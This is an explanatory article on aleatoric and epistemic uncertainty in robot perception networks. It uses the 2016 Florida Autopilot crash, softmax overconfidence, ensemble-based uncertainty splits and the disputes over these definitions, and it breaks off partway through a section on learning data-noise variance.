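# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in robot perception, and whether a robot should act on its confidence

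## What a perception network reports, and where its confidence goes

Robot perception software turns sensor readings, such as camera images and radar echoes, into a description of the robot's surroundings, such as a pedestrian nearby or a wall twelve metres ahead. Much of this work is done by neural networks, which are programs with many internal numbers, called weights, that engineers set by training on examples. Many of these networks attach a measure of confidence to each answer. An answer can be uncertain because the input is noisy or ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because training never covered inputs like it (epistemic uncertainty). In cars, this uncertainty affects public safety, and researchers soon began citing a fatal 2016 crash in Florida as an example.

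On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. Its driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance suite, which held the speed and kept the car in its lane. An oncoming truck turned left across the road. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed the driver. Neither he nor the software had braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) records that the collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both enabled but did not activate.

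Tesla explained publicly that neither Autopilot nor the driver had "noticed the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky", as quoted in the US Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology*. The news site WRAL TechWire gave much the same account and credited it to both the government and Tesla. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes the failure as a perception component confusing the trailer with the sky and passing the error on to motion planning.

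The official findings do not confirm the sky explanation. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but none related to the crash, so nobody can check the explanation against what the camera recorded. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. This is evidence against glare, but not against the possibility that a pale trailer blended into a pale sky. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system did not identify this one.

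*Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), from the vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes emergency braking that required camera and radar to agree. The camera's chip classified targets using a large set of images of vehicles from behind, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the trailer was crossing. NHTSA found no defect, and none of the dozen manufacturers and several suppliers it asked about their own emergency braking described a system, through the 2016 model year, designed to brake for crossing traffic.

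The car driver also had time to act, since NHTSA's reconstruction found that the trailer should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention. It attributed that inattention to overreliance on the automation, which it said Autopilot's design had permitted. In 37 minutes of Autopilot driving on that trip, the system detected the car driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

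The official findings do not establish that a camera able to report doubt would have saved him. Under the rule NHTSA describes, a doubtful camera reading could not have applied the brakes by itself, because the radar had to agree. A confidence estimate changes what a vehicle does only if some later part of the software uses it.

### From sensor to motor command

Those later parts usually come in a fixed order. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception uses the sensor readings to work out what is nearby, where it is, and where the vehicle itself is. Prediction estimates how other road users will move over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into commands for the steering, motor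 and brakes. Some newer systems learn perception, prediction and planning together in a single network, a design *SUPER-AD* (2025) calls end-to-end.

An error early in the chain becomes an input to every later stage. McAllister and colleagues illustrate this with an oncoming car that is about to turn across the robot car's path. Perception detects the car but misses its flashing indicator. If perception passes on only "not indicating", with no measure of uncertainty, the prediction stage receives no evidence of a turn, and the planner keeps the robot car moving.

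Suppose perception gives a 60% probability that a car's indicator is off and 40% that it is on, and that cars turn 90% of the time when the indicator is on and 5% of the time when it is off. A prediction stage that receives both probabilities can compute the chance of a turn as 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%. A prediction stage that receives only the likelier answer, "off", gets 5%. If the indicator is actually on, perception favoured the wrong answer in both cases, but only the 39% estimate gives the planner grounds to slow down.

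McAllister and colleagues argued in 2017 that every stage should therefore take probabilities as input and produce them as output. But Shah and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most autonomous vehicles still operate without capturing this uncertainty, and *SUPER-AD* similarly criticizes recent planners that account for uncertainty but overlook the part that arises in perception.

Shah and colleagues compared two prediction networks built on the same core. Trajectron++ uses only the position and motion of each road user, while HAICU also uses perception's class probabilities, for example 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian. They connected each to the same planner and ran both through nuPlan, a driving simulation in which other cars react. When the planner looked eight seconds ahead, HAICU's overall driving score was 0.79 against 0.55 for Trajectron++. At three seconds it was 0.72 against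 0.64, with overlapping margins of error, and Trajectron++ made more progress along the route. A crude baseline that assumed every car would keep its current speed scored 0.72 at eight seconds and 0.70 at three, ahead of Trajectron++ both times.

The nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU had none to work with during the simulated drives, though it had trained with them earlier on a different dataset. The experiment therefore compares a network trained with class probabilities to one trained without them, and the eight-second scores are weaker evidence for passing these probabilities down the chain than they appear.

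### What a classifier's percentage means

The probabilities in these examples come from a classifier, a network that chooses from a fixed list of labels. For each object it computes one score per label, which can be any number. It then turns the scores into a *probability distribution*, a set of probabilities over the possible answers that add up to one, such as 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian. The usual conversion is the softmax function. With scores z₁ to z_K for K labels, the probability of label i is

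p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Scores of 3 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for signpost become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. People usually call the largest of these the network's confidence. *Entropy* measures how spread out the whole distribution is. It is zero when one label has all the probability, about 0.76 bits in this example, and 1.58 bits, the maximum for three labels, when each has a third.

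The formula always divides 100% among the labels on the list, so a classifier with only these three labels may give nearly all of it to one of them even when the picture shows the side of a trailer. The result depends only on the gaps between scores. Doubling the scores to 6, 2 and 0 widens those gaps and raises pedestrian from 84% to 98%, although the ranking stays the same.

Training does little to prevent this. Engineers normally *train by likelihood*, which means adjusting the weights so that the network gives high probability to the correct labels of the training examples. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of that probability. For a photograph of a pedestrian, the penalty is 0.11 if the network gives "pedestrian" 90%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%. Because the total penalty covers only training examples, it does not penalise high confidence about kinds of image that the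 training set lacks.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. ReLU networks are a very common type whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input. As the input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and softmax turns that gap into a confidence approaching 100%. The theorem has the mild condition that no two labels' scores depend on the input in exactly the same way. Rescaling the scores afterwards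 does not fix this overconfidence.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but they also measured confidence on images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its confidence averaged 95% on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the new CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Extra training to give low confidence on random noise lowered the house-number average to 26% without reducing accuracy, but the average stayed at 76% on a collection of photographs much more like the training set.

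These are old results on small networks, and not everyone interpreted them the same way. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the proof encourages a misleading picture, because unfamiliar images do not arise from multiplying every pixel by a huge number. On this view, a deep network's confidence on a complex task reflects how strongly the features learned in training appear in the image and how familiar their combination is. The drop from 95% to 80% fits that view. Softmax confidence does fall on unfamiliar input, but in that experiment it fell too little to be a safeguard.

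The problem persists in networks newer than those of 2018. *LARAD* (2026), a paper on spotting unexpected objects on the road, still lists softmax overconfidence as one of two pervasive weaknesses in the leading methods. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a wrong answer at 95% confidence may go unquestioned, whereas high reported uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in.

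### When the answer is a quantity

Many perception tasks require estimating a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, rather than choosing from a list of labels. In its simplest form, a regression network for such a task outputs only one number, such as 20 metres, with no measure of confidence, not even an unreliable one like a softmax value.

Engineers can instead have the network output an estimate together with a *variance*, the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean. Distances of 19, 20 and 21 metres have a variance of about 0.67 square metres, while distances of 10, 20 and 30 metres have the same mean but a variance of about 67. McAllister and colleagues show a network of this general kind that estimates depth from a pair of cameras. In one illustrative image, it misjudges the depth of a red car's reflective, transparent window, and its uncertainty map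 shows high uncertainty at the same spot, as one would want.

The planner in the nuPlan experiment uses predicted variance to decide which parts of the road to avoid. For each nearby car, the prediction network of Shah and colleagues outputs several possible futures, each with an expected position and a covariance, the two-dimensional version of variance. The planner draws an ellipse around the expected position, large enough to contain the other car's centre with a chosen probability. It then widens the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles and keeps its own car outside it. A larger predicted variance closes off more road, whether or not it is accurate.

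Shah and colleagues tested this by multiplying HAICU's covariances by fixed factors before passing them to the planner. When they cut the covariances to a quarter of their original size, progress along the route rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and the average time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. The margins of error are wide, but both changes are in the direction expected from the geometry. With the same road and traffic model, the car drove more boldly because its reported uncertainty had been reduced.

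### Other weights, other roads

Standard training ends with one set of weights. Many other sets would have fitted the same examples about as well, and they need not agree on a new image. The *posterior* is the probability given to each possible set of weights after seeing the training data: two networks that label every training photograph correctly might get one half each. Averaging their answers in those proportions gives the predictive distribution, which Gillis and Trappenberg write as

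p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

where x is the input, y the answer, w the weights and D the training data. If one of the two networks gives "vehicle" 90% for the side of a trailer and the other gives 30%, the average is 60%. Either network alone would have reported its own figure with no sign that the other existed. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) names this neglect of the other possible weights as the primary cause of the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved. The integral is out of reach for all but the simplest networks, so practical methods approximate it.

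The alternatives matter most under *distribution shift*, when a network is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on Californian summers might be used in a Norwegian winter, or a camera system trained on the backs of vehicles might have to detect the side of a trailer.

When a robot reports 90% confidence on such a road, we need to know both whether the figure can be trusted and whether the robot should act on it. The figure can be trusted if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, in snow as well as in sunshine. Even an accurate figure may call for no action. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) argues that how much perception uncertainty matters in practice depends on whether resolving it would change the driving decision. A car can drive on without knowing whether an object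 on the pavement is a litter bin or a postbox. If the object could be either a litter bin or a child, the car has to decide whether to brake, look again or ask for help, and how much doubt is enough to justify doing so.

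## Data noise and model ignorance: definitions and disputed cases

When a robot cannot tell from a camera image whether a shape is a litter bin or a child, the cause may be the image or the network. Fog may have hidden the details that distinguish the two, so that even a perfectly trained network could only guess. A better sensor would help in that case. Or the image may be sharp, but the child may be wearing a carnival costume unlike anything in the training photographs. Then it would help to train the network on more photographs of children in costume.

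*Aleatoric uncertainty*, or data noise, is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer for a given input even if we knew the true relation between inputs and answers. *Epistemic uncertainty*, or model ignorance, comes from not knowing that relation, and more or better training data could reduce it.

The "true relation", written p(y | x) earlier, is the probability of each answer given the image. Among all the situations that would produce exactly this grey image, some fraction contain a child. If that fraction is one half, 50% is the best output any network could give, and the uncertainty it expresses is data noise, even though the presence of a child in any one of those situations is not random.

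### From structural engineering to machine learning

"Aleatoric" means relating to chance, and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms to an old disagreement over whether probability is the stable frequency of an event or a degree of belief. Engineers adopted the terms for risk analysis, where they have to state how likely something is to fail. Guidelines for earthquake-hazard studies, discussed in a National Academies review, attribute epistemic uncertainty to incomplete knowledge of a phenomenon and urge analysts to display it in full.

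*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gives a definition that depends on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' spelling of aleatoric) if the modeller sees none.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, instead treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and its loads, and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. For example, the wind on a building varies regardless of what anyone knows about it, but an engineer estimates the wind's statistics from a limited record, and a longer record would improve those estimates.

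In their simplest example, a structure's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and its load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a bell curve, the load has a 0.27% chance of exceeding the strength. This probability reflects variation in the strength and the load. If the engineer also doesn't know whether the average load is 20 or 25, the probability could be either 0.27% or about 1%, and only more measurements of the load will show which is correct.

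Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, restated the distinction for learning algorithms. A person predicting a coin toss and a person guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may both give each answer 50%. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but the toss would stay uncertain without a complete physical description of it.

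Hüllermeier and Waegeman define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty more exactly by comparing three predictors: the true relation, the best predictor that the chosen type of model can express (the best straight line, say), and the predictor that training actually produced. Uncertainty that remains even when the true relation is known is aleatoric. The gap between the trained predictor and the best one of its type causes *approximation uncertainty*, which shrinks as training data accumulate. The gap between the best one of its type and the true relation causes *model uncertainty*, which only a better type of model can remove. They count both as epistemic. They consider model uncertainty close to negligible for neural networks, which can represent almost any relation, but approximation uncertainty tends to be high wherever data are sparse.

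### Splitting the total into two numbers

Engineers often approximate the predictive distribution by averaging the outputs of a *deep ensemble*, a set of several networks trained separately on the same task. The uncertainty in that average has two parts, one from the uncertainty in each network's own prediction and one from the disagreement between networks.

For quantities such as distance, the split uses variance:

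total variance = mean of the variances + variance of the means.

Suppose three networks estimate the distance to the car ahead as 20, 22 and 24 metres, with variances of 1, 1 and 4 square metres. The mean of the variances is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 square metres, which counts as data noise because it is the average scatter the networks predict for this input. The three distances average 22 metres, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.67 square metres. This counts as model ignorance because it would vanish if we knew which network to trust. The total variance is about 4.67 square metres, a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres.

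For labels, the split uses entropy:

entropy of the mean prediction = mean entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information.

Suppose four networks estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian, and in fog all four output 50%. Their mean is also 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (1 bit). Each network's own prediction has the same entropy, so the mutual information is zero and all of the uncertainty is data noise.

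For a strange object, the four networks output 99%, 99%, 1% and 1%. The mean is again 50%, and the total entropy is 0.693 nats, as before. But each network's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.056 nats. The remaining 0.637 nats is mutual information, so almost all of the uncertainty is model ignorance. A planner that received only the averaged 50% could not distinguish the strange object from the fog.

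*Mutual information* also measures how much we would learn, on average, about which network is right if we were given the true answer. In the fog, all four networks made the same prediction, so the true answer would not favour any of them. For the strange object, one reliable label would almost settle which pair to believe.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses decision theory to explain why uncertainty is measured by variance in one case and entropy in the other. For a given decision, it defines uncertainty as the loss one should expect, by one's own probabilities, from the best available answer, where the *loss* is a number for how bad each error is. This definition yields the variance when the loss is the squared error of an estimated distance, and the entropy when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given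 to the true label, which is also the usual training penalty.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, go further and derive both parts of each split from the choice of loss. They measure how improbable the networks' predicted outcomes are under the true relation, and prove that the average splits into data noise, model ignorance and a bias, which is the distance between the averaged prediction and the truth.

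The bias matters a great deal for a robot because neither entropy nor mutual information measures it. If all four networks output 99% in the fog example, where the true probability is 50%, their mean entropy is 0.056 and their mutual information is zero, so the ensemble appears nearly certain. Alamri and colleagues' total is still 0.693, and the bias accounts for the remaining 0.637. Nobody can compute the bias from the networks alone, because it depends on the true relation. Four networks that learned only from the backs of vehicles could all be confidently wrong about the side of a trailer, with both uncertainty estimates close to zero.

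Even without such a shared error, the data-noise number is only an estimate. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the mean entropy of the individual predictions is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise, because it averages over models that have not fully learned the true probabilities. They trained networks on increasing shares, from 1% to 100%, of two small image collections. The noise in a test picture does not depend on the size of the training set, yet in three out of four cases the estimated noise started high and fell as the training set grew. The models were small and the benchmarks old, but the mechanism is general. A network with little training tends to spread its probabilities widely, and the formula counts that spread as noise.

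Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that data noise and model ignorance should add up to total uncertainty. When a learner has seen no data about some kind of object, its total uncertainty and its ignorance should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal and the parts must add up to the total, the data noise has to be zero, though nobody has any evidence that it is. Wimmer and colleagues suggest treating the difference between total uncertainty and ignorance as, at best, a lower bound on the true noise.

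### Adding a radar in the fog

The definition of data noise holds the input fixed, but a robot can acquire new sensors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general situation with two classes of points that overlap along one measured feature. In the overlap, no classifier can do better than give a probability. Adding a second feature separates the classes.

In the fog example, suppose the engineers add a radar that returns an echo from 90% of pedestrians and from 10% of the empty scenes that look the same to the camera. Starting from 50%, an echo raises the probability of a pedestrian to 90%, and no echo lowers it to 10%. Either way, the entropy falls from 0.693 nats to 0.325. The radar removes more than half of what had counted as irreducible noise, which additional training images from the camera could not have done.

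Adding inputs can reduce data noise but increase model ignorance, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note. With the added sensor, the network has a harder relation to learn and needs more data, so model ignorance rises at least until the engineers have collected enough paired images and echoes.

The example refutes the definition only if "irreducible" means irreducible by any means at all. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, describes adding the measurement as reformulating the problem, which seems right. The question changes from "what does this image show?" to "what do this image and this echo show?", and each question has its own amount of noise. But an engineer who takes "aleatoric" to mean that nothing can be done will make a serious mistake, because buying a sensor is an ordinary thing to do.

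### The child behind the van

Suppose a parked van hides part of the pavement from a robot's camera. The image cannot show whether a child is standing behind the van, so even a perfect network could only output the fraction of such scenes that contain a hidden child. Given only this image, the uncertainty is data noise, but the robot might reduce it by moving half a metre to the left and taking another image.

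Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci discuss the same structure in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), using a chatbot that can ask its user a follow-up question. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric if one considers only the conversation so far, but epistemic if one expects the next question to reduce it. They credit the argument to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, for whom an uncertainty may count as epistemic while the investigator keeps looking. It becomes aleatory when the investigator stops, and can "transform" back if somebody thinks of a further test.

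Under the definitions used here, the uncertainty about the van stays aleatoric even when the robot moves, because moving changes the input but not what the network has learned about how images relate to children. This is consistent, but it gives "more data" two meanings that are easy to confuse. The network learns about images in general from training data, while a second look provides information about this particular pavement. A robot can often reduce its uncertainty within a second by looking again, but retraining takes days or weeks. A single number for "reducible" uncertainty would hide this difference. When a second look is worthwhile is a question for decision theory, which comes later.

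### A model too simple for the world

A distance estimator might use only a pedestrian's height in the image. An adult 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 17 metres then appears the same height as a child 1.1 metres tall at 11 metres. If adults and children are equally common at this apparent height, an estimator with unlimited training will predict a mean of 14 metres with a variance of 9 square metres. Ten estimators trained this way would all give the same prediction, so the variance split assigns all of the variance to data noise and none to model ignorance.

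But the image also shows body proportions, clothing and where the feet touch the road. A richer model could use these cues to tell the child from the adult, so most of the apparent noise would be due to the original model's limitations.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the variance of 9. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one camp that defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains for the best model of the chosen type after infinite data, which makes this variance aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify it as epistemic, since choosing a stronger model can reduce it. Their classification fits the definition of data noise given above, which refers to the true relation rather than the best approximation a limited model can reach. It fits the definition of model ignorance less well, because more data of any kind would not change this estimator.

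The same effect is known outside machine learning. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* reports that simpler earthquake models have larger aleatory variability and smaller epistemic uncertainty than detailed ones. Less knowledge therefore appears to be missing from a crude model than from a detailed one. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) concludes more generally that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the chosen class of models, since a richer model can find structure in what a simpler one treats as noise.

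Some writers prefer a separate category for doubt about whether the analyst's frame, meaning the variables, the categories and the class of models, is adequate. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this doubt "ontological" and reserves "epistemic" for uncertainty about quantities inside the frame. The previous section's classifier, which had only the labels pedestrian, cyclist and signpost, is an example. When it is shown the side of a trailer, no assignment of probabilities to those labels is correct. More pictures of the three labelled classes will not help, because somebody has to add a label.

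### Training data from the wrong place

Researchers often define model ignorance as the part of uncertainty that disappears with more training data, and often measure it as mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the measure contradict each other.

The proof uses a small example with two kinds of input, summer images and winter images. The training set contains only summer images, whose labels are coin flips. The labels of winter images all depend on a single hidden fact, which is equally likely to be true or false and has no influence on the summer labels. A learner can therefore only assign 50% probability to each label for a winter image. Anyone who knew the hidden fact would be certain of the label, so the noise is zero and the mutual information is the full 0.693 nats. Adding a million summer images would not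 change that value, but adding one labelled winter image would reduce it to zero.

All of this uncertainty therefore counts as epistemic under the measure, but none of it does under the definition, because more of the same training data never reduces it. Young proposes replacing the two categories with three: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce.

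Young also works out the case where the training set contains a little of everything, as real ones usually do. If the hidden fact predicts winter labels with 90% reliability, the learner's ignorance starts at 0.368 nats. Ten labelled winter images reduce it to less than 0.007 nats. But if the ordinary data stream contains one winter image in a million, at least a quarter of the ignorance remains after 780,000 images. A company collecting data in California is in a similar situation with snowy roads.

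A natural objection is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other, not just by more of the same data. Young concedes that most practitioners would say so if asked, but replies that their procedures follow the narrower meaning, as when a system responds to high model ignorance by sampling more images from the same roads. The wording "more or better training data" avoids the contradiction, but it combines two different instructions to the engineer, to collect more of the same data or to collect data elsewhere.

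### Exactly two hypotheses left

In the most puzzling case, two learners make the same prediction, but it is unclear which is more ignorant. Suppose a robot encounters silver figures in a town square that may be street performers or statues. One learner considers every possible share of performers, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. Another has narrowed the possibilities to two, that all such figures are performers or that none are, and gives each an even chance. Both predict a 50% chance that the next silver figure is a performer.

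For the learner with two hypotheses, mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. For the learner with the even spread, it is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits are counted as data noise. Wimmer and colleagues, who discuss the case in abstract form, consider this ranking backwards, because an even spread over all possibilities is the standard way to represent knowing nothing, while a learner with two hypotheses left has ruled out almost everything. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

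Measuring ignorance by the number of hypotheses not yet ruled out reverses the ranking, and the learner with two remaining hypotheses has almost no ignorance. Kirchhof and colleagues regard both answers as equally well grounded. They add a third approach, which measures ignorance by how much training data lay near the input, but the example does not contain enough information to apply it.

When four networks in an ensemble output 99%, 99%, 1% and 1%, the mutual information is 0.637 nats. If they output 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the average is still 50%, but the mutual information is only 0.106 nats, a sixth as much. A robot with an alarm threshold of 0.3 nats would respond to the first case but not the second, even though the disagreement in the second case also suggests model ignorance.

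The properties that Wimmer and colleagues list for a good measure of ignorance do not imply the answer "close to zero" for two hypotheses, although Kirchhof and colleagues say they do. One property is that ignorance is greatest for the even spread. Another is that ignorance must not fall when belief spreads further outwards around the same average. Moving all belief from the middle to the two ends, 0% and 100%, is such an outward spread, so the learner with two hypotheses must be at least as ignorant as the learner with the even spread, who is already at the maximum. Both properties can therefore hold only if the two learners are equally ignorant. In the stricter version, where spreading must increase ignorance, no measure can satisfy both.

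The intuitions conflict because they serve different purposes, and no single number measures ignorance for all of them. Mutual information is the right measure for deciding whether to collect one more label. With that label, the learner with two hypotheses can identify the correct one, while the other learner learns little. Someone who wants to know how much the learner has already ruled out should count hypotheses or measure the range they cover.

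### A real distinction, a modeller's choice, or too few words

Li and colleagues would say that the distinction survives these cases, because variation in the world and gaps in an observer's knowledge are fundamentally different, and engineers who blend them risk biased results. Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues that also defends the distinction and attributes its problems to the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

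Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, as quoted by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, argue that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have an unambiguous meaning only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and that the same uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. An engineering study, *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, shows how much this classification can affect a result. It estimates the probability of a leak twice, first treating the time at which damage begins as the epistemic variable and then treating the damage's growth rate as the epistemic variable. The average estimate is the same both times, but the upper and lower bounds around it are very different. A reader who took those bounds for the true margin of error would be relying on an arbitrary choice of variable.

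An engineer chooses the sensors, the list of possible answers and the roads on which the robot will drive. Once these are fixed, so is the amount of data noise, so "a modeller's choice" suggests more freedom than there is. The roads matter because they affect how likely each answer is for a given image. The same grey image, for example, is more likely to contain a child outside a school than on a motorway. The radar, the van and the over-simple distance estimator seem paradoxical only if someone changes the sensor, the viewpoint or the model but keeps the old label for the uncertainty.

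Kirchhof and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to answer. They list nine schools of thought, several of which contradict each other, and argue that a strict two-way division hinders practical work. They advise keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels, but stating each time exactly what the label means and which task the estimate is for.

Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the framework altogether. They find that the influential papers that brought the terms into deep learning around 2017 use "aleatoric" for four different quantities and "epistemic" for three. "Aleatoric" can refer to the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, the average entropy of the individual predictions, or the entropy a model would retain after infinite data, and these need not be equal.

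Their alternative defines reducible uncertainty as the current total minus the total expected after unlimited further data. Making this precise requires specifying the loss, how the model learns, and the policy for gathering data. For Young's winter images, the result depends on the policy. None of the uncertainty is reducible if the policy gathers only summer images, but all of it is if the policy also gathers winter ones.

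On this view, mutual information estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and the estimate can be poor. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin and treats every bias as equally likely. The total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits, the same as for the silver figures. Many tosses will remove the entire bit if the coin is two-headed, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 bits is an average over all the coins the learner considers possible, and it is far from the correct value for both of these coins.

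These criticisms are largely correct, and anyone who reads "epistemic uncertainty: 0.4" in a technical document should ask what the author computed. But the distinction is still useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that mutual information works better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next, even in tests where total entropy better estimated what unlimited data would achieve. They suggest that mutual information tracks what the next few labels will teach, which is what matters when labels arrive in small batches. The distinction helps robot makers in a similar way. Many images with high total uncertainty are foggy, and paying people to label them teaches a network little.

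Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that if an agent must answer immediately, the source of its uncertainty may not matter, only the total. The source matters when the agent can decline, delay or gather more information, and most robots can do at least one of these. Using this distinction requires estimates that separate noise from ignorance, but in practice the two estimates often rise and fall together, as a later section reports.

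Distinguishing noise from ignorance also matters because ignorance makes errors occur together. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this reason more important than knowing which uncertainty can be reduced. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in ten in any single image. If the misses come from sensor noise that varies independently between images, the chance of missing the same pedestrian three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the detector has instead never learned to recognise one pedestrian in ten, perhaps those in wheelchairs or in costume, it will miss the same people in every image, and the chance of three misses in a row is still one in ten. Although the miss rate in a single image is the same in both cases, a safety calculation that treats the ignorance as noise will underestimate the chance of three misses by a factor of a hundred.

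## How a network learns to estimate data noise

The three networks in the previous section each reported a variance along with a distance. Training data contain no such variances, because a laser scanner can measure the true distance at each pixel of a photograph but not the size of error to expect there. The network has to learn the variance from its own errors, which a change to the training penalty makes possible. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed this method in 1994, and *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied it to images pixel by pixel.

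### A second output and its loss

The network's last layer splits in two. One branch outputs the estimated distance, μ, and the other outputs a variance, σ². The engineer assumes that the true distance y scatters around μ in a bell curve with that variance, which gives y the probability density

p(y | x) = [1 / √(2πσ²)] exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)).

Training by likelihood penalises the negative logarithm of this density:

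(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ² + ½ log 2π.

The last term is the same whatever the network outputs, so engineers drop it. The other two make up the *Gaussian loss*.

A larger variance shrinks the first term, the squared error divided by twice the variance, but raises the second, which penalizes high variance at every pixel. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the total is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. The error on a new image is unknown, so the best the network can learn to predict is the average squared error over training pixels that look alike to it. That average equals the data noise if the distance estimates for those pixels are as accurate as possible.

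Suppose a network puts a car's reflective window at 23 metres when it is really at 20, and a patch of road at 10.5 metres when it is really at 10. The loss at each pixel depends on the variance the network reports:

| Reported variance (m²) | Loss at the window (error 3 m) | Loss on the road (error 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.31 | −0.19 |
| 9 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.30 |

At the window, a variance of 9 gives a much lower loss than 0.25, but a variance of 100 makes the loss worse again. On the road, any variance above 0.25 increases the loss. A network that reported high noise everywhere would therefore have a higher loss on every easy pixel.

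The variance also controls how strongly each pixel affects training. The derivative of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − y) / σ². At the window, this is 12 if the variance is 0.25 and only 0.33 if it is 9. Kendall and Gal call this effect learned attenuation. It limits the damage from wrong labels if the network can learn which kinds of pixel tend to have them.

In practice the second branch outputs s, the logarithm of the variance, and the loss becomes ½ exp(−s)(y − μ)² + ½ s. Any value of s gives a positive variance, and the software never divides by zero.

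Engineers could instead learn a single variance for all pixels, which statisticians call *homoscedastic* noise. The estimated distances would then match those from ordinary squared-error training, and the variance would settle at the average squared error over the training set. This single variance describes the camera and network in general, but it is the same for a blank wall as for a textured street. A variance that changes with the input, or *heteroscedastic* noise, can be high for the wall, where the image contains few clues to distance. A robot needs this kind of variance to treat some parts of an image more cautiously than others.

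### Noise on a classifier's scores

A softmax classifier can already express data noise by outputting 50% for a foggy image, and Kendall and Gal acknowledge that every classification task has this input-dependent uncertainty. They also wanted classifiers to have the attenuation, so they added the noise to the scores before the softmax.

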